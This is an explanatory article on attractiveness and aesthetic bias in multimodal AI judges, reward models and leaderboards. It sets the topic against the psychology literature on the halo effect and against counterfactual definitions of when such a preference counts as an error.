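# Attractiveness and aesthetic bias in multimodal models that grade, rank and moderate

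## How multimodal models grade, rank, moderate and reward

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People now use such models to judge job applications, photographs, posts and the output of other models. Human judges tend to let a person's good looks influence how they rate that person's other qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. A model that learned from human writing and preferences might do the same.

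*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) rendered résumés, such as a nurse's, as page images in two versions, one with text alone and one with a headshot added. A multimodal model received each version with the job description and the same instruction to act as a strict résumé grader and return only a number from 0 to 100. Both versions list the same work history and degree, so any difference between their scores comes from the photograph or from chance.

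Yu and colleagues' dataset contains 60,884 invented applicants in five occupations, from nurses to construction labourers. An image generator made the headshots from a short description that fixed age, race, gender, a white background and formal attire. They acknowledge that the description didn't specify hairstyle or glasses. It also didn't specify how attractive the face was. That is fine for studying gender and race, but studying looks requires the same résumé with two different faces.

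In *Blinded by Context*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) tried to hold the applicant's face constant and change only the scene around it. They gave models a résumé alone, then the same résumé with a social-media-style picture of the applicant hiking, cooking or posing in an office, and asked for ten ratings of competence each time. So experiments that add a photo and check whether the score changes do not all answer the same question.

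### Four jobs

In a typical multimodal model, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model processes these together with the words of the prompt. The language model then writes its answer, including any numerical score, as text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the model is scoring a job application, the photograph and the work history feed the same computation, and nothing in the process keeps them separate.

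A model judge is a multimodal model prompted to score, compare or classify something. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) write the scoring version as a function f(Q, I, R) → y, where Q is a question, I is an image, R is the response being scored and y is a whole number from 1 to 10. They say multimodal models are increasingly used to grade image captions, answers about pictures and visual reasoning.

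The simplest of these jobs is scoring against a rubric, a written list of what to grade. In the text-only hiring prompt from *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, the model rates applicants from 1 to 10 on competence, agency (taking initiative and leading projects) and fit with the role. Yu and colleagues describe résumé screening by language models as expanding rapidly, but they are referring to language models in general, and a screening system may not receive an image of the applicant's face.

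Models also choose between candidates. In one prompt from *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a model is given a job description and two résumés and told to pick the stronger match or declare a tie. Developers use the same format to compare two AI systems' answers to one question. In *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested 13 small open models in that role on answers about charts, because some companies can't send private data to an outside provider and need a judge they can run themselves.

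Moderation means deciding whether an image breaks a rule. The model usually outputs a category, and somebody has to decide which categories count as a violation. For example, *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier with four levels (neutral, low, medium and high) to detect sexual content in generated images, and counted everything except neutral as a hit. A more lenient platform could count only high and keep many of the same pictures. Evidence that multimodal models do this work on live platforms is thin. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) named content moderation, along with hiring, as a decision in which people increasingly use language models, but it doesn't tell us how many platforms show these models pictures of people.

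The last job is producing a reward. A reward model gives an image, usually together with the prompt that produced it, one number for quality. Abdel Magid and colleagues list where developers of image generators use that number:

- to filter the images that go into a training set
- to evaluate finished generators
- to fine-tune a generator, so that it makes more of what scores well
- to pick the best of several images made for one prompt

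A reward model only needs to output a score, so it does not have to be a chatbot or write any text. In fine-tuning, that score changes what the generator makes next, an effect that grading, ranking and moderation do not have.

### Scores, pairs and forced choices

A judge's preference can look strong or weak depending on how a researcher asks for it. Some researchers ask the judge to score one item at a time, as Laskar and colleagues did on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Others use pairwise choice, where the judge picks between two items and can sometimes call a tie.

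A forced choice is a question that allows only two answers, such as honest or dishonest. In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues come close to this with some of their questions. They show a model two photographs and ask, yes or no, whether the person in the first is more educated than the person in the second. The sensible reply is that a photograph can't settle this, but the yes-or-no format leaves no room for it.

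Suppose a model gives "honest" a probability of 48 per cent for one face and 52 per cent for another. A researcher who always takes the likelier word will record "dishonest" for the first face and "honest" for the second every time, and the effect will look total. If the researcher asks for a score out of five instead, both faces may well get a 3. The underlying difference between the faces is four percentage points in both cases. Effect sizes from forced choices and rating scales therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

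In pairwise comparisons, many judges favour the answer in a particular position. Laskar and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers and checked whether the verdict changed. Among the models that followed the required format often enough to count, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from about 36 to 79 per cent. These were small models (under 10 billion parameters) released by early 2025, so we can infer little from these results about the best current systems. If a judge picks whatever comes first 60 per cent of the time, and the better-looking applicant always comes first, she will appear to win 60 per cent of the time because of her looks. An easy precaution is to ask in both orders and average the results, or to keep only the verdicts that stay the same after the swap.

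Scores can also vary by chance. A model normally picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities, and a number called the random seed determines those picks, so the same page can get a different score with a new seed. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces this randomness. Kim and colleagues ran their open models at a low temperature of 0.1 but still tested each variation three times.

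The amount of variation between repeated runs depends on the model. Lee and colleagues report a variance of 0.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller open model. If these are in squared points on their ten-point scale, a variance of 1.7 means a standard deviation of 1.3 points for one score and about 1.8 points for the difference between two. A résumé's score could therefore rise or fall by almost two points when a photo is added, even if the photo has no effect. Averaging over 100 independent pairs reduces the chance error in the difference to about 0.18 points, which is small enough to detect a real shift of half a point.

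### How people's choices become a reward

A human preference model is a reward model trained on people's choices between images. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early one, trained on 137,000 expert comparisons.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected comparisons from the public through a web app. A user types a prompt, receives two images and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user chooses again. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues used more than half a million of these choices to train PickScore, which many later papers use. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, hired annotators, who had to qualify by agreeing with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair on aesthetics, how well the image matched the prompt and overall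 coherence. Ma and colleagues set no fixed standard for weighing these criteria because they considered preference subjective.

The training target is the same idea in most of these models. Each image gets a score r, and the scores have to predict the choices:

P(image 1 preferred to image 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It gives 50 per cent when the scores are equal and approaches 100 per cent as image 1's score rises further above image 2's. Kirstain and colleagues write it as e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), which becomes the logistic form when the top and bottom are divided by e^r₁.

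If two images made for the same prompt score 10.55 and 9.61, the average scores that HPSv3 gives to the image generators Kolors and CogView4, the difference is 0.94. Since e^−0.94 is about 0.39 and 1 / 1.39 is about 0.72, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first image 72 per cent of the time. If the second image instead scores 8.20, the average for the older Stable Diffusion XL, the difference is 2.35 and the prediction rises to 91 per cent. HPSv3 also treats each score as uncertain and averages the formula over that uncertainty, which pulls its predictions somewhat closer to 50 per cent.

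The model's scores predict people's choices badly at first, and training corrects them. For each pair, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the image the person chose. If the person picks the 72 per cent favourite, the loss is 0.33 and the scores change only slightly. If the person picks the other image, the loss is 1.27, and the correction is about two and a half times as large and pushes the scores closer together. Over a million comparisons, the model learns to give higher scores to images with features that people reliably choose.

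The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave the predicted choices unchanged. A score of 10.55 therefore means nothing alone, and PickScore's numbers can't be compared with HPSv3's. The label also records which image won but not why, so the training data doesn't distinguish an image that won because it followed the prompt from one that won because someone liked the face in it.

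The users' choices are also noisy. On choices it hadn't trained on, PickScore predicted the user's pick with 70.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.0 per cent for human experts (friends and colleagues of the researchers) and 56.8 per cent for random guessing. The accuracy measure gives half credit for some ties. The experts didn't know what the user wanted from the prompt, which probably explains much of their difficulty.

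### Elo ratings

Leaderboards of image generators often rest on the same kind of comparison, with a scale borrowed from chess. An Elo rating is a score computed from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. If generator A has rating R_A and generator B has rating R_B, the expected share of wins for A is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A lead of 124 points means winning about 67 per cent of comparisons, because the exponent is −0.31, 10^−0.31 is about 0.49, and 1 / 1.49 is about 0.67.

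After each comparison, A's new rating is its old rating plus K × (result − E_A), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls the size of the change. With K at 32, a generator rated 1124 that beats one rated 1000 gains only 10.5 points, because it was favored to win. If it loses, it drops 21.5 points. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

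This is the preference formula in different units. One point of reward difference equals about 174 Elo points, so the 0.94 gap between the two images above would be about 163 Elo points. A small advantage can change a close ranking, since a generator that wins 52 per cent of its comparisons, for whatever reason, sits 14 points above its rival.

Each update depends on the current ratings, so the same results in a different order give slightly different final ratings. One remedy is to run the calculation many times and average the results, as *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) does with 10,000 simulations built from people's choices between images.

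## The halo effect in human judgment

Psychologists have studied the halo effect for more than a century, first by looking for suspicious patterns in ratings and later by showing different photographs to different raters.

### Ratings that agree too well

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the halo effect its name in a 1920 article, *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. He examined the ratings that army officers gave their men for physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character. Some agreement between these is reasonable, since an intelligent officer may well lead better. But Thorndike thought the correlations were too high and too similar to one another. (A correlation of 0 means that two ratings have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.)

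*Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook by Bingham and Freyd, repeats the correlations that Thorndike reported for one officer's ratings of 137 aviation cadets: 0.64 between intelligence and character, 0.58 between intelligence and leadership, and 0.51 between intelligence and physique. It's hard to see why physique should correlate with intelligence almost as closely as leadership does. For three other raters, physique correlated on average 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike concluded that raters tend to "think of the person in general as rather good or rather inferior" and let this feeling influence each separate rating.

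However, the "physical qualities" on the army's form included neatness, voice, bearing and energy, and an intelligent cadet might really do better on some of those. William Cooper's 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*, distinguishes true halo, the part of the correlation between ratings that reflects a real correlation between the qualities, from illusory halo, the part that the rater adds.

A simple model shows why the ratings alone can't separate them. Suppose each of two qualities has a variance of 1 and their true correlation is ρ. The rater perceives both correctly but adds the same general impression to each, and this impression has variance h and is unrelated to the qualities themselves. The correlation between the ratings is then:

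r = (ρ + h) / (1 + h)

The correlation of 0.51 between ratings of intelligence and physique could reflect different amounts of halo. If the true correlation is zero, h has to be about 1.04, so the general impression varies slightly more than the qualities do. If the true correlation is 0.3, h is about 0.43, and if it is 0.51, h is zero. Random errors in the ratings would complicate this further by lowering the observed correlation.

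Correlated ratings can arise even when no rater lets one judgment influence another. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, imagine a football player and a drama student who rate other men. The football player likes hearty men and admires brawn, while the drama student likes wit and a lean face. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each rater will give the same men high marks for both likability and looks, even though he judges the two separately.

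Lower correlation between a person's marks doesn't necessarily mean that the ratings are more accurate, although trainers long treated it as a sign of better rating. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, tested this with 108 people who evaluated videotaped performances. Some were trained to avoid rating errors such as halo, some to rate accurately, some to do both, and some received neither kind of training. The error training reduced halo but didn't change accuracy. The accuracy training made ratings more accurate, but adding the error training made them less accurate than the accuracy training alone did. The error training probably taught people to spread out their marks, even for those who deserved similar marks on everything.

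In 1993 Murphy, Jako and Anhalt argued that true and illusory halo can't be separated in a real workplace, because ratings depend heavily on what each rater happened to see. They added that halo sometimes makes ratings more accurate. To show that looks cause a judgment, a researcher therefore needs an experiment that changes only the looks.

### Personality from a photograph

*What Is Beautiful Is Good*, published in 1972 by Karen Dion, Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Walster, describes the best-known early experiment on looks. Sixty students at the University of Minnesota, half of them women, each received three yearbook photographs that other judges had sorted into attractive, average and unattractive. The students rated each person on 27 personality traits and guessed how happy the person's life would be, how good a spouse and parent they would make, and what sort of job they would hold.

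The researchers combined the trait ratings into an index of how socially desirable each personality seemed. On this index, attractive people averaged 65.4, average-looking people 62.4 and unattractive people 56.3. The students also expected the attractive people to have better jobs and marriages. They rated the attractive people slightly lowest as parents, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

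The step from unattractive to average on that index (6.1 points) is about twice the step from average to attractive (3.0). On predicted overall happiness, the average and attractive people scored the same. Griffin and Langlois found a similar pattern in 2006, when adults and children rated unattractive people as less sociable, less altruistic and less intelligent than either average or attractive people. So at least part of what people call a beauty premium is a penalty for being unattractive. Researchers can't separate the premium from the penalty if they compare only attractive and unattractive faces.

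The Minnesota students judged strangers from their faces alone. Five years later, Nisbett and Wilson called this the weak version of the halo effect. A rater who knows nothing about a stranger's kindness has to guess, and assumes that good qualities go together. In the strong version, the rater has enough information to judge the quality separately, but the general impression changes the judgment anyway. The strong version is more worrying for anyone who grades work or screens applications, because a general impression can still distort their judgment when they have the evidence in front of them.

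### The same essay with different authors

David Landy and Harold Sigall tested something close to the strong version in *Beauty Is Talent* (1974). Sixty male undergraduates each graded an essay about the effects of television. Half of them read a well-written version and half read a poor one. A third of each group found a photograph of an attractive woman attached as the author, a third found a photograph of an unattractive woman, and a third received no photograph. That makes six groups of ten. The students marked the general quality of the essay from 1 to 9, and the groups gave these average marks:

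| Essay | Attractive author | No photograph | Unattractive author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well written | 6.7 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Poorly written | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Each row uses the same essay text, so the differences in score within a row can only come from the photograph or from chance in who was assigned to which group. The gap between the two women is 0.8 points for the good essay and 2.5 points for the bad one, on a scale that spans only 8 points.

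Compared with the column without a photograph, an attractive author gained 0.1 points on the good essay and 0.5 on the bad one, whereas an unattractive author lost 0.7 and 2.0. Most of the effect is again a penalty for being unattractive. The writing still mattered, since every group preferred the good essay. But the good essay by the unattractive author beat the bad essay by the attractive author by only 0.7 points, whereas readers who saw no photograph rated the good essay 1.9 points higher than the bad one.

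Looks may matter more for the bad essay because good work leaves less doubt about the writer's ability. A muddled paragraph could come from a promising student having an off day or from somebody with nothing to say, and the photograph may influence which explanation the reader favours. Landy and Sigall's design can't confirm this. A ceiling on the marks isn't a good explanation, because 6.7 is well below the maximum of 9.

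Ten students per group is very few. If individual marks had a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. Chance could then easily explain the 0.8-point gap on the good essay by itself, but would be unlikely to explain the 2.5-point gap on the bad one.

In the original experiment, all the graders were men and both supposed authors were women. Robert Kaplan repeated it in 1978 with graders of both sexes. Men again rated the attractive woman as more talented, while women rated her as less talented, though not by a statistically significant amount. When Kaplan attributed the essay to a man, the supposed author's looks had no clear effect on ratings by either sex. The original result may therefore reflect how young men in the 1970s graded young women more than how people grade in general.

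Landy and Sigall's experiment is the closest of the classic studies to the job of an automated grader that receives a piece of work with a face attached. Nisbett and Wilson noted that it isn't strictly a study of the halo effect, because it varied a single attribute rather than the overall impression, and measured the mark for a piece of work rather than for a personal quality. They still thought it supported the strong version of the effect, since the readers had the whole essay to judge.

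### Raters who deny the influence

Nisbett and Wilson tested whether people notice the halo effect in their own judgments. They filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same man, a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a strong French accent. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed discussion and trusted his students. In the other he was cold and said he gave weekly quizzes because students couldn't otherwise be trusted to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one version, then rated how much they liked him and how appealing they found his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent.

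Viewers gave the warm version of the instructor an average of 5.48 on the eight-point liking scale and the cold version 3.18. A large majority of those who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while a large majority of those who saw the cold version found the same man's appearance irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, compared with very few of the second. Here personality influenced judgments of looks, the reverse of the effect Dion found with photographs.

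To check whether the instructor had simply smiled more in the warm interview, Nisbett and Wilson played both tapes without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in the two versions. The students who heard the interviews had therefore judged his appearance differently because of what he said.

The researchers then asked 34 of the original students whether liking or disliking the instructor had affected their other ratings. Most said it had not, and the rest were split evenly on whether it had raised or lowered them. The researchers asked another 56 the reverse question, whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Students who had seen the cold version said that all three had made them like him less, which reversed the actual causation. Nisbett and Wilson concede that this group could be partly right,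 if the man's accent and looks were mildly off-putting to begin with. When the experimenters pressed them afterwards, most students still denied that how much they liked him had influenced their other ratings, some of them heatedly.

This is why later researchers rarely rely on asking judges what influenced them. A teacher who sincerely says that a pupil's face made no difference may be wrong, and the only way to find out is to compare the marks given to pupils with different faces.

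### How large the effect is

Meta-analyses combine many such experiments. They usually report Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average ratings of attractive and unattractive people, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. A d of 0.5 means attractive people were rated half a standard deviation higher on average.

The most useful meta-analysis for this purpose is *What Is Beautiful Is Good, But…*, by Alice Eagly and colleagues (1991), which groups the experiments by the kind of quality people judged. The last column below converts each d into the chance that a randomly chosen attractive person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unattractive one, assuming ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread.

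| Quality judged | d | Chance that the attractive person scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Social competence | 0.68 | 68% |
| Adjustment | 0.52 | 64% |
| Potency (strength, dominance) | 0.49 | 64% |
| Intellectual competence | 0.46 | 63% |
| Integrity | 0.13 | 54% |
| Concern for others | 0.01 | 50% |

Research has found that people expect attractive men and women to be popular and at ease. They don't particularly expect them to be honest or kind, so "what is beautiful is good" is a poor summary if "good" means morally good. They also tend to expect attractive people to be vainer than others.

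In 2000, Judith Langlois and colleagues reported 11 meta-analyses in *Maxims or Myths of Beauty?* They found that people agree about who is attractive. The reliability of groups of raters was about 0.90 within a culture and 0.94 across cultures, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This agreement matters because shared tastes add up across thousands of raters instead of largely cancelling out, as private tastes would. Langlois and colleagues also found that people judge and treat attractive adults and children more favourably, even when they know them.

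They also reported a true halo: attractive people do show somewhat more of some desirable traits and behaviour. An earlier review, by Alan Feingold in 1992, found that good-looking people were more popular and more socially skilled, but that measures of their personality and mental ability hardly differed from other people's. This suggests that the stereotype has some basis for social competence, perhaps because people who get friendlier treatment have more chances to practise. It has almost none for intelligence, although Eagly's table shows that raters see a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

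For jobs, the standard reference is a 2003 meta-analysis by Megumi Hosoda, Eugene Stone-Romero and Gwen Coats, which found an average d of 0.37 across outcomes such as hiring and promotion decisions. This means the more attractive candidate has about a 60 per cent chance of coming out ahead. Professionals were as susceptible as students, and job-relevant information about the candidate made no reliable difference. The effect was smaller in more recent studies. A newer Texas A&M University meta-analysis of 65 studies, described in *‘Beauty bias’ strongly shapes who we view as leaders* (Lawson, 2026), found that looks also affect who people see as leadership material.

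Most of these experiments compare faces that researchers picked for being clearly attractive or clearly unattractive. Real applicants usually differ much less, so the effect on a typical pair should be smaller than a d of 0.37 implies.

### Grades before and after remote teaching

Laboratory raters have no stake in the outcome, so teachers who grade their own students may behave differently. The economist Adrian Mehic tested this in *Student Beauty and Grades under In-Person and Remote Teaching* (2022). He had outside raters score the faces of engineering students in Sweden, then compared the scores with the students' grades before the pandemic and during it, when teaching moved online and teachers saw much less of their students.

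When teaching was in person, more attractive students of both sexes got higher grades in non-quantitative courses, where teachers interact more with students, but not in quantitative courses such as mathematics. This suggests that intelligence alone doesn't explain the advantage, since more intelligent students should also do better in mathematics. When teaching went online, the grades of attractive women in non-quantitative courses fell, but the advantage for attractive men persisted.

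Mehic concluded that discrimination explains the premium for women but probably not for men. Attractive men may have had some trait, such as confidence or persistence in group work, that helps in those courses whether or not the teacher sees them. The pandemic also changed things other than the visibility of faces, such as how students worked together and how exams ran, and these changes could have affected some students more than others. But to produce the same result, they would have to have hurt attractive women in particular, and mostly in the non-quantitative courses.

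### When beauty hurts

In *Beautiful but Dangerous* (1975), Harold Sigall and Nancy Ostrove gave 120 students an account of a crime and asked them to choose a prison sentence of 1 to 15 years for the woman who had committed it. In one version she obtained a key illegally and stole $2,200 from a flat, and in the other she persuaded a man to invest $2,200 in a company that didn't exist. Some students saw an attractive photograph of her, some saw an unattractive one, and some saw none.

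The students gave the attractive burglar an average of 2.8 years, compared with 5.2 for the unattractive one and 5.1 for the one without a photograph. For the swindle, they gave the attractive woman 5.5 years and each of the others 4.4, presumably because they thought she had used her looks to deceive the victim. This increase is less than half the size of the reduction for burglary, so the evidence that attractiveness can harm a defendant is weaker than the evidence that it can help. Unlike in the essay marks, an unattractive face made almost no difference to the burglary sentence, and the effect came almost entirely from leniency toward the attractive defendant.

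Attractiveness may also bias hiring. Madeline Heilman and Lois Saruwatari reported in 1979 that good looks helped both men and women who applied for clerical jobs, but among applicants for managerial jobs they helped men and hurt women. They called this the "beauty is beastly" effect and attributed it to raters seeing attractive women as more feminine, and therefore as a poor fit for jobs the raters think of as masculine. The finding hasn't held up consistently. In a 1996 study by Marlowe, Schneider and Nelson, unattractive women had the worst prospects, both for being hired and for later reaching an executive post.

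A test that looks only for a benefit from beauty would miss the cases where beauty hurts. If the test averages across decisions where beauty helps and decisions where it hurts, the mean effect could be close to zero even if beauty changes some prison sentences by years.

### The same face with and without a filter

These experiments mostly compare photographs of different people. An attractive student and an unattractive student in a yearbook may also differ in expression, clothing or how much sleep they had, and a handful of faces is too few to average out these differences. Some researchers tried to solve this by showing raters the same woman with and without make-up. In some studies she seemed more competent and professional with make-up, but in others there was no significant difference. Applying make-up to hundreds of people is also expensive.

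Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, used a popular beauty filter instead. They took 462 photographs of men and women of different ages and ethnicities from two research collections and ran each through the filter, which smooths skin, removes wrinkles and reshapes features such as the eyes, nose, chin and lips. The resulting 924 images form 462 pairs, each showing the same person in the same pose.

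Gulati and colleagues then recruited 2,748 people online. Each person rated ten images from 1 to 7 for attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability, happiness, femininity and unusualness. Nobody saw the same individual both with and without the filter, and the researchers didn't tell anyone that half of the pictures were altered. At least 25 people rated each image (about 30 on average), and the researchers used the median for each image.

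The filter raised the attractiveness ratings of all but 18 of the 462 faces and lowered none. The typical face gained one point on a seven-point scale. On average, women gained 1.53 points and men 1.34. Middle-aged people gained 1.57, older people 1.38 and young people, who started highest, 1.18. Faces that were initially less attractive gained more. This is partly because a face already near the top of the scale has little room to rise, and because a face whose first rating was low by chance will tend to score higher the second time, whatever the filter does.

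People also rated the filtered faces as more intelligent, more trustworthy, more sociable and happier than the originals, and all four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Each pair shows the same person, so real differences in intelligence or honesty can't explain the higher ratings. This rules out true halo, which Thorndike's correlations could not do.

It's less certain that attractiveness alone raised the ratings. A filter that removes wrinkles can also make someone look younger or better rested, and one that reshapes the lips could make them look more cheerful. I'd expect this to affect the happiness ratings most, so their rise probably isn't purely a halo effect.

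The increase in trustworthiness does not necessarily contradict Eagly's near-zero figure for integrity. A study with 462 pairs can detect a very small shift, so a statistically significant increase may still be tiny. Trustworthiness may also cover more than integrity, since people can trust someone for seeming competent.

Gulati and colleagues also compared faces with each other, separately within the originals and within the filtered set. For each quality they fitted a straight line:

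rating = β₀ + β₁ × attractiveness + ε

Here β₁ is how many points the rating rises for each extra point of attractiveness, and ε is the part of the rating that attractiveness doesn't explain. β₁ was positive for all four qualities in both sets, so more attractive faces got higher ratings with or without the filter. But the slope for intelligence was much flatter after filtering. The share of the variation in ratings that attractiveness explained fell by about 90 per cent for intelligence and about 60 per cent for trustworthiness. If attractiveness had explained 20 per cent of the variation in intelligence ratings before filtering, it would explain about 2 per cent afterwards.

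Part of this drop could come from the filter making faces more alike, because attractiveness can explain less when it varies less. But that alone wouldn't flatten the slope, so the benefit of extra attractiveness probably also levels off once a face is attractive enough. This would fit the older experiments in which average and attractive people scored about the same and unattractive people did worse.

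Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters could therefore reduce the halo effect. This might work if everybody used them. But if only one applicant filtered her photograph, she would still get the higher ratings found in the paired comparison, and the other applicants would be worse off than before.

The paired images and their ratings also give researchers a human baseline for testing models. In *Judging Books by Their Cover*, Gulati later looked for the same bias in seven open multimodal models.

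## When an aesthetic preference is an error, and how to measure it

A judge can score a better-looking applicant higher without making a mistake. The applicant may be more qualified, or the job may be in modelling. To call the difference an error, a researcher has to know what the judge was asked to assess and what score the same applicant would have received with a different face.

Let S be the score, Q the quality that the question is about, and A an incidental aesthetic cue, which is a visual feature (a pretty face, smart clothes, bright lighting) that has no bearing on the question. The judge makes an error if changing A alone changes S while Q and the task stay the same:

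S(Q, A = attractive) ≠ S(Q, A = plain)

A model's scores vary between runs, so S is the average over many runs. For the badly written essay in Landy and Sigall's experiment, the two sides were 5.2 and 2.7.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines this more generally. X(z) is the input that a model would have received if some feature Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two values z and z′. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide, for each use, which features ought to be irrelevant, since the mathematics doesn't determine this.

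### Two weaker tests

Nobody can observe the same applicant with two different faces, so researchers often look for patterns in ordinary data. They may check whether S is unrelated to A across all applicants (demographic parity) or among applicants of equal Q (equalized odds). Either test can miss the error or flag a judge that doesn't make it.

In a hypothetical pool of applicants for a sales job, we know each applicant's true quality on a ten-point scale. Attractive applicants average 6 and plain ones 5. Every attractive applicant went to a private school and no plain applicant did, but the school has no effect on how well anyone sells. The table shows four possible judges. Each gap is the attractive applicants' score minus the plain applicants' score.

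| How the judge scores | Effect of changing only the photo | Average gap overall | Gap at equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quality, plus 1 for a plain face | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Quality, plus 1 for a private school | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Quality, plus 1 for an attractive face, minus 1 for a private school | +1 | 1 | 0 |

The judge in the first row is perfect but fails the overall test, because the attractive applicants in this pool are better. The judge in the second row passes the overall test by marking attractive people down. The judge in the third row ignores the photo but still produces a gap at equal quality. That gap is unfair to the plain applicants, but it comes from a preference for private schools. The judge in the last row has an attractiveness bias that a second bias hides.

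Veitch and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a counterfactually invariant model must pass one of the two weaker tests. The required test depends on how the feature and the outcome came to be related in the data. Passing it doesn't prove invariance, and the two tests generally conflict.

Some researchers have disputed how different these ideas are. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls a prediction fair to a person if its distribution would be the same had that person belonged to another group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argued that this is much the same as equal outcomes across groups. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) replied that neither condition implies the other, even approximately. The table supports the reply for a judge that sees photographs, since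 the second judge gives equal averages but still treats every individual differently according to their face.

Kusner and colleagues' definition also covers effects that an edited photograph can't test. If good looks helped someone get into the private school, then changing that person's looks from birth would also change the school, and the third judge would fail the definition. Swapping the photo on a finished application measures only the direct effect of the face. Mediation analysis, which separates an effect into the paths it takes, can address the indirect effects.

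### Biases that resemble a halo

Attractiveness bias is any change in a judgment, in either direction, caused by how attractive the person looks. An attractiveness halo is the type of attractiveness bias in which an attractive person gets credit for other good qualities. The longer sentence given to the attractive swindler in Sigall and Ostrove's experiment is an example of attractiveness bias without a halo.

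If race, gender or age varies with attractiveness in the test images, a bias involving one of them can look like a bias towards attractiveness. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If members of one race also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, the insurer overcharges them without recording their race. Similarly, a judge that gives higher scores to smooth skin will give lower scores to older people. If the attractive faces in a test are also younger, a researcher can't tell whether the judge favours beauty or youth.

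Leniency is easier to separate, because a lenient judge raises everyone's score. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for ratings of written summaries with a many-facet Rasch model, a common tool in educational testing:

log [P(score is c + 1) / P(score is c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ is how hard it is to score well on that criterion, and τ is how hard it is to get from score c to the next one. A strict rater has a high ρ, which lowers the odds of a higher score equally for every summary. To represent an attractiveness bias, the equation would need another term that depends on the face.

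Models can differ greatly in how severely they mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models marked the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the strictest averaged 189 points below them. Yet all the models' marks correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, so checking only correlation would have missed the difference. The average mark fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. If an employer used a model to score mostly attractive applicants before such an update and mostly plain ones after it, the drop in scores caused by the update would look like a large attractiveness bias.

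### Hard cases

A casting agency that wants a fashion model has to consider appearance. Editing a candidate's face changes Q as well as A, so a change in the score isn't an error. The agency's judge would still be in error if it gave candidates higher marks for punctuality because they were better-looking. A request for striking faces also doesn't justify a preference for white faces.

A reward model should prefer a beautiful face if the prompt asks for one. If the prompt asks for a tired fisherman of seventy, extra beauty is irrelevant at best. But most prompts, such as "a woman reading on a train", don't mention looks, so whether a preference for beauty is an error depends on what the score is for. As *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* points out, the people whose choices trained PickScore were told to click the image they personally preferred. If they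 preferred prettier faces, a model that predicts their choices is correct to favour prettier faces too. The preference becomes an error when a developer treats the same score as a measure of image quality. ImageReward's raters had narrower instructions, to judge match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, so a preference for beauty is harder to defend there even as a prediction of those judgments.

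An examiner can't give credit for words nobody can make out, so a lower mark for illegible handwriting isn't an aesthetic bias. The bias appears when every word is readable and the untidy version of an answer still gets a lower mark for its argument. A researcher can check legibility by asking the model to transcribe the tidy and untidy versions before scoring them. If the transcripts match, legibility probably doesn't explain the difference in marks.

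Whether a cluttered chart deserves a low score depends on the question. Clutter matters if the judge is grading the chart's design, since a chart should make its numbers easy to read, but not if the judge is checking whether the chart shows that sales rose and can still find the sales figures. Similarly, a grader might deduct marks for an ugly but legible colour scheme in a design course, but shouldn't in an accounting exam.

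Attractive people are somewhat more socially skilled on average, so a judge with only a photograph could guess social skill slightly better by favouring them. Favouring them is still an error under the definition above, because editing someone's nose in the photograph doesn't change their social skills.

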